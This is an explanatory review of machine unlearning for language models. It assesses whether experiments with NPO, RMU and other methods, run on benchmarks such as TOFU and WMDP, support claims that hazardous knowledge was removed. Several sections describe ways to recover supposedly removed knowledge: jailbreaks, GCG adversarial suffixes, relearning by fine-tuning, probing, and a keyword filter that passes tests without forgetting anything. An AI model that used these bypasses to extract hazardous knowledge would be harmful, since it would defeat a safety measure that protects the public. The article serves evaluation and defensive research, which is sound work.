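# Whether experiments on machine unlearning support its safety claims

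## What unlearning methods do and what their authors claim

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove the influence of chosen data, or of a chosen body of knowledge, without full retraining. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and early researchers studied it mostly on image classifiers and mostly as a privacy tool. Much current work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous collections of text, and they memorise some of that text.

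The original motive for machine unlearning was data-deletion law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Copyright is a second motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), mentions the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. It also mentions a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned.

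In AI safety, unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such help, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model no longer had. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call legal deletion the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data. A dangerous capability is harder to remove than a record because it has no clear boundaries, and a model may rebuild it by combining harmless things it still knows.

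### Exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning

Every unlearning task starts from a forget set, the data or questions that represent what the model should lose, and nearly always a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The ideal result is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining is simple but usually takes too much computation. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that the original training of Llama2-7b, a small model by today's standards, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics processor time.

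Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the deleted data. Training involves chance, so one recipe can yield many different models. Xu and colleagues therefore call unlearning exact only if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of test prompts is not enough. SISA, a well-known exact scheme, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models whose shards held the data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical for modern language models because they need a special training pipeline from the outset and a great deal of storage.

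Approximate unlearning, in the strict sense, allows the model to differ from a retrained one but requires a proof, under stated assumptions, that the difference stays within a bound. The known algorithms with such proofs don't scale either. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note that these algorithms require the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, and that computing it is intractable for a large language model.

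The remaining methods, including all those described below, are heuristic. The researcher chooses a loss function (a number that training drives down) whose minimum should resemble forgetting, trains the model on it for a while, and checks the result. Many authors also call these methods "approximate", which blurs the distinction between them and methods with a proven bound. That distinction matters here because experiments are the only evidence that a heuristic method has removed anything.

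When the target is hazardous knowledge, such as virology, nobody can list all the documents the model learned it from. The forget set is therefore a sample of those documents, and there is no model retrained without them for comparison.

### The main methods and their loss functions

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

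Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the response to it and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of preserving the rest of what the model learned. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. Much of the variation between methods is in the forget loss.

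**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and, in its pure form, drops the retain term:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Lowering this number makes the text to be forgotten less likely, but Eldan and Russinovich explain why the method is crude. Suppose Harry Potter introduces himself in a passage with "my name is Harry". Penalising the word "Harry" makes the model worse at predicting what follows "my name is", without making it forget the novels. Most tokens in any text can similarly be predicted from general knowledge of the language.

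The push is also weakest while the model is confident in the right answer and strongest once that answer has already gone. For a single predicted token, the push on the right answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. Since $\log \pi_\theta$ has no lower limit, training can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improves briefly, then general ability drops to zero and the model produces gibberish.

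**Gradient difference**, or GradDiff, restores the retain term:

$$L_{GD} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

It trains the model to make the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely at the same time. The retain term limits how far the model drifts, but the forget term can still decrease without limit.

**Negative preference optimization**, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by keeping only the rejected one:

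$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{ref}$ is the model as it stood before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

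which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was. With $\beta = 1$, a response whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value gets a weight of about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still about 0.89, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. So NPO is gradient ascent with a brake that engages example by example. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, they report the first reasonable results when the forget set is half the data or more, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

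**SimNPO** removes the reference model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that NPO measures progress by distance from the starting point, though the starting points differ. Some responses were barely memorised and need little work, yet NPO goes on pushing them away; and at the outset, when the model and the reference are identical, every example gets the same weight. Their loss looks only at how likely the response is now:

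$$L_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a margin. Dividing by length gives an average per token, so long responses don't look forgotten just because they are long. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the SimNPO weights before the division by length are about 0.95 for a response whose typical token has probability 0.9 and 0.18 for one whose typical token has probability 0.1, whereas NPO starts both at weight 1. SimNPO therefore focuses training on responses the model is still likely to produce. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the method to individual scientific claims.

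**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with this pair of losses:

$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\|^2\right], \qquad L_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - M_{0}(t)\big\|^2\right]$$

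$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ is the same activation in the original model. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector fixed before training, and $c$ scales it. Training minimises $L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain}$, which moves the activations on hazardous text towards the single large, meaningless vector $cu$ and keeps those on other text where they were. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever a hazardous subject comes up.

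An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues found that the effect came entirely from the size of the activations, not the direction, so they switched to a random vector. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, and the edited model scores better on a truthfulness test while still losing the target knowledge.

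RMU changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers. That makes it cheap, and it leaves most of the network as it was.

### Three strengths of safety claim

"The model has unlearned this" can mean several things, and a safety case depends on which one is meant. A useful way to sort these meanings is by threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change and what resources they have.

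The weakest version is an ordinary-use claim that people who use the model in normal ways do not get the knowledge from it. Because this claim is about typical behaviour, a sample can support it if the sample resembles real use, with paraphrases, indirect questions and other languages as well as the phrasing in the forget set. The model must also stay useful, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything would otherwise pass. Xu and colleagues add a simple step, which is to set the pass marks for forgetting, retained ability and side effects before looking at the results.

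A stronger, query-only claim is that a determined user who can send the model anything, but has no access to its weights, will not get the knowledge out. No sample of normal prompts can establish this, because a single working strategy refutes it. The evidence has to come from determined attempts to break the method with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and the attack budget has to be stated. The interface also matters, because some providers return the probabilities behind each answer, and some let customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own data. Li and colleagues address fine-tuning by having the provider unlearn after the customer's fine-tuning and immediately before serving the model, so the customer never gets to train an unlearned model.

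The strongest claim is a weights claim, that someone who holds the model's parameters cannot easily restore the knowledge. This is the relevant claim for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and for any model whose weights might be stolen. It is limited to easy restoration because anyone can teach a model anything with enough data. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable criterion, under which unlearning for safety has failed if there is any way to recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that contain little or none of the target knowledge. In either case, the knowledge must have been in the model all along.

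When the training data do contain the target knowledge, the fair comparison is with a model that never had it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its tests. If the unlearned model learns the material faster than a model trained without it, some of the knowledge remained. A claim about what the weights contain therefore needs relearning tests, which train the unlearned model further, with several kinds of data and different amounts of training.

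An attacker with the weights can do everything a query-only attacker can, and a query-only attacker can do everything an ordinary user can. A method that withstands the stronger attacker therefore also withstands the weaker one and holds up in ordinary use, but a good result in ordinary use doesn't show that the method will withstand either kind of attacker.

### Two founding papers on this scale

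Eldan and Russinovich published the Harry Potter experiment in October 2023 and described their method as, to their knowledge, the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models. For each token in the books, they estimated what a model that had never seen the books would have predicted, then trained Llama2-7b on those generic predictions rather than reversing the loss.

They found the generic answers in two ways. They trained a copy of the model further on the books to see which tokens became more likely. Those tokens were specific to Harry Potter, so they marked them down. They also used a dictionary to replace about 1,500 names and expressions with generic ones, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch, so that the original model would continue the text as though it were about someone else. The unlearning itself took about one GPU-hour.

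Eldan and Russinovich claim in their abstract to "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". They tested this with 300 prompts meant to draw out knowledge of the books, and graded the completions for familiarity. GPT-4 did the grading while they searched for settings, but it was inaccurate enough that they inspected the final model's completions by hand. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 training steps, while scores on common benchmarks fell by two or three points at most. The model still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it still completed a prompt about wizarding insults with the right word. Eldan and Russinovich judged that these leaks revealed no more than one could learn from Wikipedia.

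That is evidence for an ordinary-use claim, and the authors more or less say so. They warn that a test built on prompts and completions could be "blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", compare checking unlearning to jailbreaking, and released the model so that others could attack it, which they did. A follow-up, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), says in its subtitle that removal "is harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian brought back facts about the characters. Asking a question in Russian is ordinary use, so even the ordinary-use claim held only for the kind of prompt the authors had tried.

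In the second, more ambitious paper, from March 2024, Li and colleagues wrote for companies that keep their models behind an interface. They therefore assumed an attacker who sees output tokens and their scores but never the internal activations. Their central, query-only claim is that even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge a malicious user needs. The Center for AI Safety's launch page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, more bluntly announced a method that "removes hazardous knowledge".

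The main results come from four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The drop was much larger on MMLU's ordinary virology questions, which are close to the biosecurity target, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. Results were similar for the larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

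Multiple-choice accuracy under a standard prompt is evidence about ordinary use. Li and colleagues ran two further tests for the query-only claim. First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer off the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that jailbreaks a model when added to a prompt. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but had produced only gibberish on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

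GCG uses the model's gradients, which a query-only user would not have, so in that respect the test was harder than the claim required. But it covered only two prompts, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, and its authors call it qualitative. It also used an existing attack without adapting it to RMU. Łucki and colleagues later recovered most of the lost accuracy with adapted attacks.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because RMU alters so few layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they report applying RMU to a related model, Mistral-7B, and then training it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. The model's performance came back, and they conclude that RMU does not reduce the risk from openly released models.

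They claim a little more in their discussion. They first state that unlearning also reduces risk for open models, because nobody could misuse them "out of the box", and then concede that relearning is a threat the work does not address. These passages are compatible if the claimed benefit for open models covers only ordinary use, but someone who read only the opening sentence would take the claim to be broader.

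Fan and colleagues go further than Li and colleagues by listing robustness against relearning among the merits of SimNPO, which is a step towards a claim about the model's weights.

### The usual experiment

Most method papers since then have followed the same sequence, which begins with obtaining a model. Researchers either take an off-the-shelf model and try to remove something it already knows, as in the Harry Potter and WMDP work, or teach a model invented facts and then try to remove those, as in TOFU. Using invented facts makes it practical to produce a true retrained model for comparison, because researchers only have to repeat the short teaching phase without the forget set. Researchers who start with an off-the-shelf model have no such model to compare against.

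The forget and retain sets usually come with the benchmark, but authors still have some choice. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues' forget set contained the scientific papers from which the benchmark's questions were drawn, but not the questions themselves. For the retain set, they used Wikipedia articles instead of the general biology texts they had collected. RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because closely related retain data tended to restore the lost material.

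The authors then compare their method with several baselines, which are existing or simple methods. Each has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate or the weight $\alpha$. Li and colleagues searched over settings for three baselines on Zephyr-7B, found that all three did poorly, and did not run them on the two larger models.

Researchers then always measure at least how much of the forget set the model retains and how much of its general ability survives. Dorna and colleagues collected nine methods and sixteen ways of evaluating them from three leading benchmarks in one software library, and they say the field doesn't agree on which evaluations are best. Researchers typically conclude that their method offers a better trade-off between forgetting and usefulness than the baselines.

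Some papers also run a recovery test, which is any attempt to get the supposedly removed knowledge back out of the model. Dorna and colleagues' library supports three kinds: further training, probing of the model's internals, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and can accidentally restore forgotten material. Because this step is optional, a paper can complete all the others and report a clear improvement over its baselines without testing the model beyond ordinary use.

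## How benchmarks decide what counts as forgetting

Most claims about unlearning rest on a benchmark, a shared task with its own data and questions. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning. Of these, 82% tested their methods with separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

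People who build an unlearning benchmark pick a target, supply text to unlearn and text to preserve, write the test questions, and choose the models to test. Any of these choices can make a method look better than it is.

### Four common benchmarks

For *TOFU* (2024), the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial run with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and kept using words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. So for the final version, the researchers fixed details such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance and seeded the titles with words from real books. They train a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, and an unlearning method must then remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To check what else the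 model still knows, they ask it about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

They have in mind a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget it. They deliberately avoided famous people, questioning what it would mean to forget a former president who appears throughout the training data. Hazardous knowledge is closer to the president's case, because it is also spread over many documents.

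*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of real documents, BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. The news articles to be forgotten total 0.8 million tokens, compared with 0.15 million for TOFU. The benchmark tests whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether anyone could detect that the text had been in its training data. It also measures how much other knowledge survives, and how a method performs on larger forget sets and repeated requests. Of eight methods tried on models with 7 billion parameters, most reduced recitation and recall to some degree, but only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data, and many damaged the model's general ability.

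MUSE suits copyright and privacy requests, which name particular documents, but the boundary between what to forget and what to keep can still be unclear. In its test on the Harry Potter novels, the material to keep is a fan wiki that repeats many facts from the books. If a model answers a question about a spell, the answer may come from the novels it was supposed to forget or from the wiki.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, chose 200 famous people, ranked by Wikipedia page views. An unlearning method receives the model and a name, such as Stephen King, but no text to unlearn. Jin and colleagues suggest creating the forget set by having the model write about the person. They test forgetting with 13,131 questions, 6,984 of them worded as attacks, for instance by asking the model to play a role. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring knowledge, drawn from the pages linked in the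 person's Wikipedia article.

For RWKU, Jin and colleagues kept only the forget questions that LLaMA3 8B had answered correctly, so a wrong answer from that model after unlearning means that something changed. A different model might have got some wrong before unlearning, and those errors would look like forgetting. RWKU tests knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, but it consists of biographical facts, each about one named person. Jin and colleagues count that clear boundary as an advantage over hazardous knowledge. The boundary also makes success on RWKU weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge of a subject without clear boundaries.

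WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the only one of the four benchmarks that targets dangerous knowledge. The public release contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and the rest on chemistry. An early version of the WMDP paper gives the total as 4,157. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing the questions. Specialists first worked out how an attacker might proceed. Because publishing the most dangerous material would have helped attackers, they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were unsure that unlearning chemistry would be worth the loss of general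 ability.

They also tested the proxy by comparing accuracy on the public questions with accuracy on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was similar on the two sets, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on more sensitive ones in the same format. It is weaker evidence about misuse because, as Xu and colleagues point out, WMDP measures question answering and not harmful action.

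Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use that knowledge. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an unaltered model, but after unlearning, a low score could also mean that the model still has the knowledge and can no longer express it in the benchmark's format. Li and colleagues also warned that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues found four papers that tested unlearning on WMDP alone.

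### Why taught facts are easier to remove

The model is trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors in one short round of fine-tuning, so all its information about them depends on the resulting change in its weights. An unlearning method only has to undo part of this recent change, and it has the complete text that caused it. The facts are also isolated, because nothing else in the model depends on details such as the occupation of an invented novelist's father.

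Knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove. Jin and colleagues note that a single fact may come from many training documents, and that finding them all is very hard. Such knowledge can also be tied to things the model should keep, as virology is to how vaccines work. Xu and colleagues conclude from the studies they review that how removable knowledge is depends partly on the stage of training in which the model learned it. They list a newer benchmark, DUAL, that separates facts learned in pretraining from those learned in fine-tuning.

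A good TOFU score is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge from a pretrained model. A bad score is more informative, because a method that fails to remove isolated facts, even when given the full text to be forgotten, is unlikely to do better on virology. All four baselines that Maini and colleagues tried scored badly.

Synthetic benchmarks have the advantage of an exact retrained model for comparison. In TOFU, this is the same starting model trained only on the fictional authors that are not being forgotten. WMDP has no such model, so researchers who use it usually aim for 25%, the score for guessing. But a model that had never read the hazardous papers might score higher, because general knowledge of biology helps to rule out wrong options. Lowering an unlearned model's score to 25% would then remove more than the targeted knowledge.

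For this reason, Thaker and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the benchmarks, suggest that researchers may do well to focus on removing fine-tuned data. One of their most informative experiments depends on a retrained model.

### Retain tests that stay far from the target

In that experiment, Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to be forgotten and the other about an author to be kept. In their example, the retrained model makes up an answer about the forgotten author and correctly names the other. The unlearned models generally treated the two authors alike. One model, trained to prefer refusals, replied that it was not sure it could help. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then corrupts the prompt. The classifier labeled the whole prompt a retain question, and the model answered both parts correctly,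 including the part it was supposed to have unlearned.

Over the full set of paired questions, both methods did much worse on the retain half than when they received the same question alone. Gradient ascent, the older method, did about as well either way, though its score on single questions was lower to begin with. Testing the questions only separately would not have shown this strength.

Thaker and colleagues used only the kind of prompts that an ordinary user might type, with no strange strings of characters, optimised attacks or other languages. A failure on these prompts therefore counts even against a claim limited to ordinary use.

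For WMDP, researchers took the MMLU questions meant to test harmless knowledge and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text to be unlearned. They left the right answer in place. On college biology, accuracy fell by 2% for the original Zephyr-7B and by 20% for the version unlearned with RMU. Over all subjects, it fell by 12% and 27%. One hazardous word among the options may be enough to trigger the noise that RMU puts into the activations, which would disrupt the model's processing of the whole question.

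An average over MMLU would reveal little of this damage even without the altered options. RMU lowered the MMLU average by one point, despite the 26.5-point drop in virology and a fall in computer security from 65% to 45%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, those two drops would lower the average by only about 0.8 points. Someone who saw just the average would conclude that RMU had done almost no harm, although it had removed most of the knowledge the model could show in two legitimate subjects.

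Li and colleagues attributed this damage partly to using Wikipedia as the retain set, which doesn't show the method which biology to keep. They released the closer texts, which they had set aside, so that others could use them. More than two years later, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used Wikipedia text as the retain set and MMLU to measure what the model retained.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, around the overlap between forget and retain sets that others avoid. One of their examples is a person asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question doesn't fit neatly in either set, because it is medical but botulinum toxin can also be used as a weapon. BLUR extends TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and the Harry Potter task with paired questions like those of Thaker and colleagues. For all except TOFU, it also supplies texts for relearning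 tests.

The relearning texts fall into three groups by how closely they relate to the target. The closest texts are loosely related to it but leave out the answers. The middle group is general college biology for WMDP and text about car brands for RWKU. The most distant is always 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The table gives the results for NPO. Each number measures how much of the original model's answer reappears in the unlearned model's answer, from 0 to 1. High numbers are good in the two retain columns and bad in the forget columns.

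| Task | Retain question alone | Retain question paired with a forget question | Forget question after unlearning | After closest text | After middle text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| RWKU | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Pairing the questions cut the retain score by half or more on every task, and the other methods Hu and colleagues tested show the same pattern. Some of that fall may have nothing to do with unlearning, because they always compare against the original model's answer to the retain question alone and give no score for the original model on the paired version. In one of their examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem quite differently when another question comes before it. So the direction of the result is believable, but its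 size is uncertain.

Higher scores in the relearning columns also may not mean that a model recovered knowledge. On the Harry Potter task and WMDP, training on closely related text raised scores the most, which fits the idea that the knowledge had survived. But training on Lorem ipsum filler, which contains no biology, also nearly doubled the WMDP score. The unlearned WMDP models were producing text close to gibberish, even on harmless questions, and the original model assigned that text extremely low probability. Any further training might restore some fluency, and fluent text shares more words with the original answer whether or not the facts are right. On RWKU, filler slightly lowered the score for all three methods tested.

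BLUR also repeats the experiment with altered MMLU options, this time drawing the inserted term at random from a long list. RMU dropped from 61.0% to 49.7%. NPO lost less than a point and gradient ascent gained slightly, perhaps because these methods make hazardous terms less likely, so a wrong option containing one is easier to reject. The weakness therefore affects only some methods, and the usual combination of WMDP and unaltered MMLU questions does not reveal it.

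### Questions that a keyword filter can pass

Each question-answer pair in TOFU is about one author, and nearly all pairs contain that author's full name. Thaker and colleagues used this to write a filter that searches the question and the answer for the names of forgotten authors and returns a fixed refusal whenever it finds one. The filter refused every forget question in the two smaller TOFU tasks and 99.7% in the largest, and it refused no retain questions. It missed only one pair, which gave just the author's surname.

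The filter does not change the model. Someone with the weights could leave it out, and a user could get around it by describing an author without giving the name. Thaker and colleagues accept that filters can be useful safeguards in practice. They object that when forget and retain questions are this easy to tell apart, a method can score well by recognising the test.

This has happened by accident too. An early version of ECO reported leading results on WMDP, using a classifier trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the text supplied for unlearning. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question. The word "college" appears in the names of many harmless MMLU subjects but not in those of the WMDP subjects, and the classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, below the 50%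 expected from guessing between forget and retain.

The format of the questions can also make a method look more effective than it is. Eldan and Russinovich tested their Harry Potter model by having it complete text, but Thaker and colleagues cite later work in which the same model correctly answered multiple-choice questions about the books. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use several formats and hold back some questions in formats that a method's designers have not seen.

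### Small models from 2023

Most of these experiments use models that were already small when they came out. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) ran TOFU on Llama-2-7B and on Phi-1.5, which has just over a billion parameters. BLUR uses Llama-2-7B, Zephyr-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) ran its WMDP experiments on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, both from 2023.

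Researchers have good reasons to use small models. They need access to the weights, want to compare their results with earlier papers, and have limited hardware; Hu and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors. But small models also make the task easier, because they have less hazardous knowledge to lose. Zephyr-7B scored 44% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning, only 19 points above guessing. A method that lowers its score to 25% has removed the knowledge these questions can detect, from a model that had fairly little to begin with. Nobody can tell from this result how well the method would work on a model that starts near 100%.

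Larger models may also store the same fact in more ways, or infer a missing fact from others, which would make removal harder to achieve and confirm. Lizzo and Heck list scaling to models with billions or trillions of parameters among the open problems. The WMDP paper contains one of the few comparisons across sizes. In an early version, CUT, the predecessor of RMU, lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 points for Zephyr-7B and 3.9 points for Yi-34B, and the two models ended with similar scores on the hazardous questions. Two models from different developers cannot establish a trend, and both are far smaller than the models whose misuse worries people most.

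## What the scores measure

Researchers usually take a low score on the forget set to mean that the model has forgotten the material. But a score can also be low because the model worded its answer differently from the reference answer, or because unlearning left it unable to answer any question. A model can score high by guessing well.

### Scoring a single answer

The main score on WMDP is **multiple-choice accuracy**, the share of questions for which the model gives the correct letter (A, B, C or D) the highest probability. A wrong answer shows only that another letter had a higher probability. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows a model unlearned with RMU that picked the wrong option on a biology question but still revealed sensitive information in its written explanation.

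**ROUGE** measures word overlap with a reference answer. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. On TOFU, where reference answers are full sentences, most of the overlap can come from words that carry no information. One unlearned model answered that an invented author predominantly writes fantasy, when the right answer was historical fiction. The model had lost the fact, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report a score of 0.8, because the rest of the sentence matched. ROUGE works better on MUSE, where the reference is only a keyword or a number.

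The **truth ratio** compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar but false one. In the form that Dorna and colleagues use, it is

$$R = \frac{p(y_{\text{true}}|x)}{p(y_{\text{true}}|x) + p(y_{\text{false}}|x)}$$

where $y_{\text{true}}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer. A value of 0.5 means that the model has no preference. If the two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, the ratio is 0.8. It is still 0.8 if unlearning makes both answers a thousand times less likely, so the ratio can miss a large change in what the model actually writes. It can also detect a preference for the truth that the written answers no longer show.

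**Extraction strength** measures how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

$$ES = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must be given to produce the rest correctly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. A related score, exact memorisation, is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Both scores depend on exact wording, so a model that retains a fact but would phrase it differently can score low.

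### Written answers on WMDP

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested how far multiple-choice results carry over to written answers in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biosecurity material, and had each resulting model answer the questions in both formats. They graded the written answers by an entailment score, the share of answers that a separate language model judges to imply the correct answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.70.

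NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on multiple choice, both close to guessing. On written answers, NPO scored 0.02 and RMU 0.16. The RMU model therefore still answered about one question in six correctly, although its multiple-choice score suggested that the knowledge was gone. ELM, which trains a model to answer as a novice would, scored 0.38. A larger grading model and GPT-4o-mini produced much the same pattern across methods, so the differences don't depend on one grader.

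NPO's 0.02 is not evidence of clean removal either, because a model that can hardly write will leak very little, whatever knowledge it retains. In one example, the NPO model answered by repeating the same meaningless string. Fan and colleagues found that the probabilities of all four answer letters had dropped to similarly low values under NPO, whereas RMU had mostly changed their order. The NPO model also scored 46% on MMLU, against 60% for RMU, and did much worse at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems.

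Reisizadeh and colleagues found the same thing in a different model, Zephyr-7B. They added a fifth option to the WMDP questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, and the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time. Its free-form answers were gibberish. Researchers can distinguish this from selective forgetting only if they also ask for written answers on harmless subjects. MMLU doesn't include them because it is a multiple-choice test.

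### Comparing a model with a retrained one

TOFU's headline score, **forget quality**, depends on having a retrained model. Researchers compute the truth ratio of every forget question in both the unlearned and the retrained model, then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two sets of numbers. The test uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(t) - F_{\text{retrained}}(t)\big|$$

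$F(t)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $t$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high value is good.

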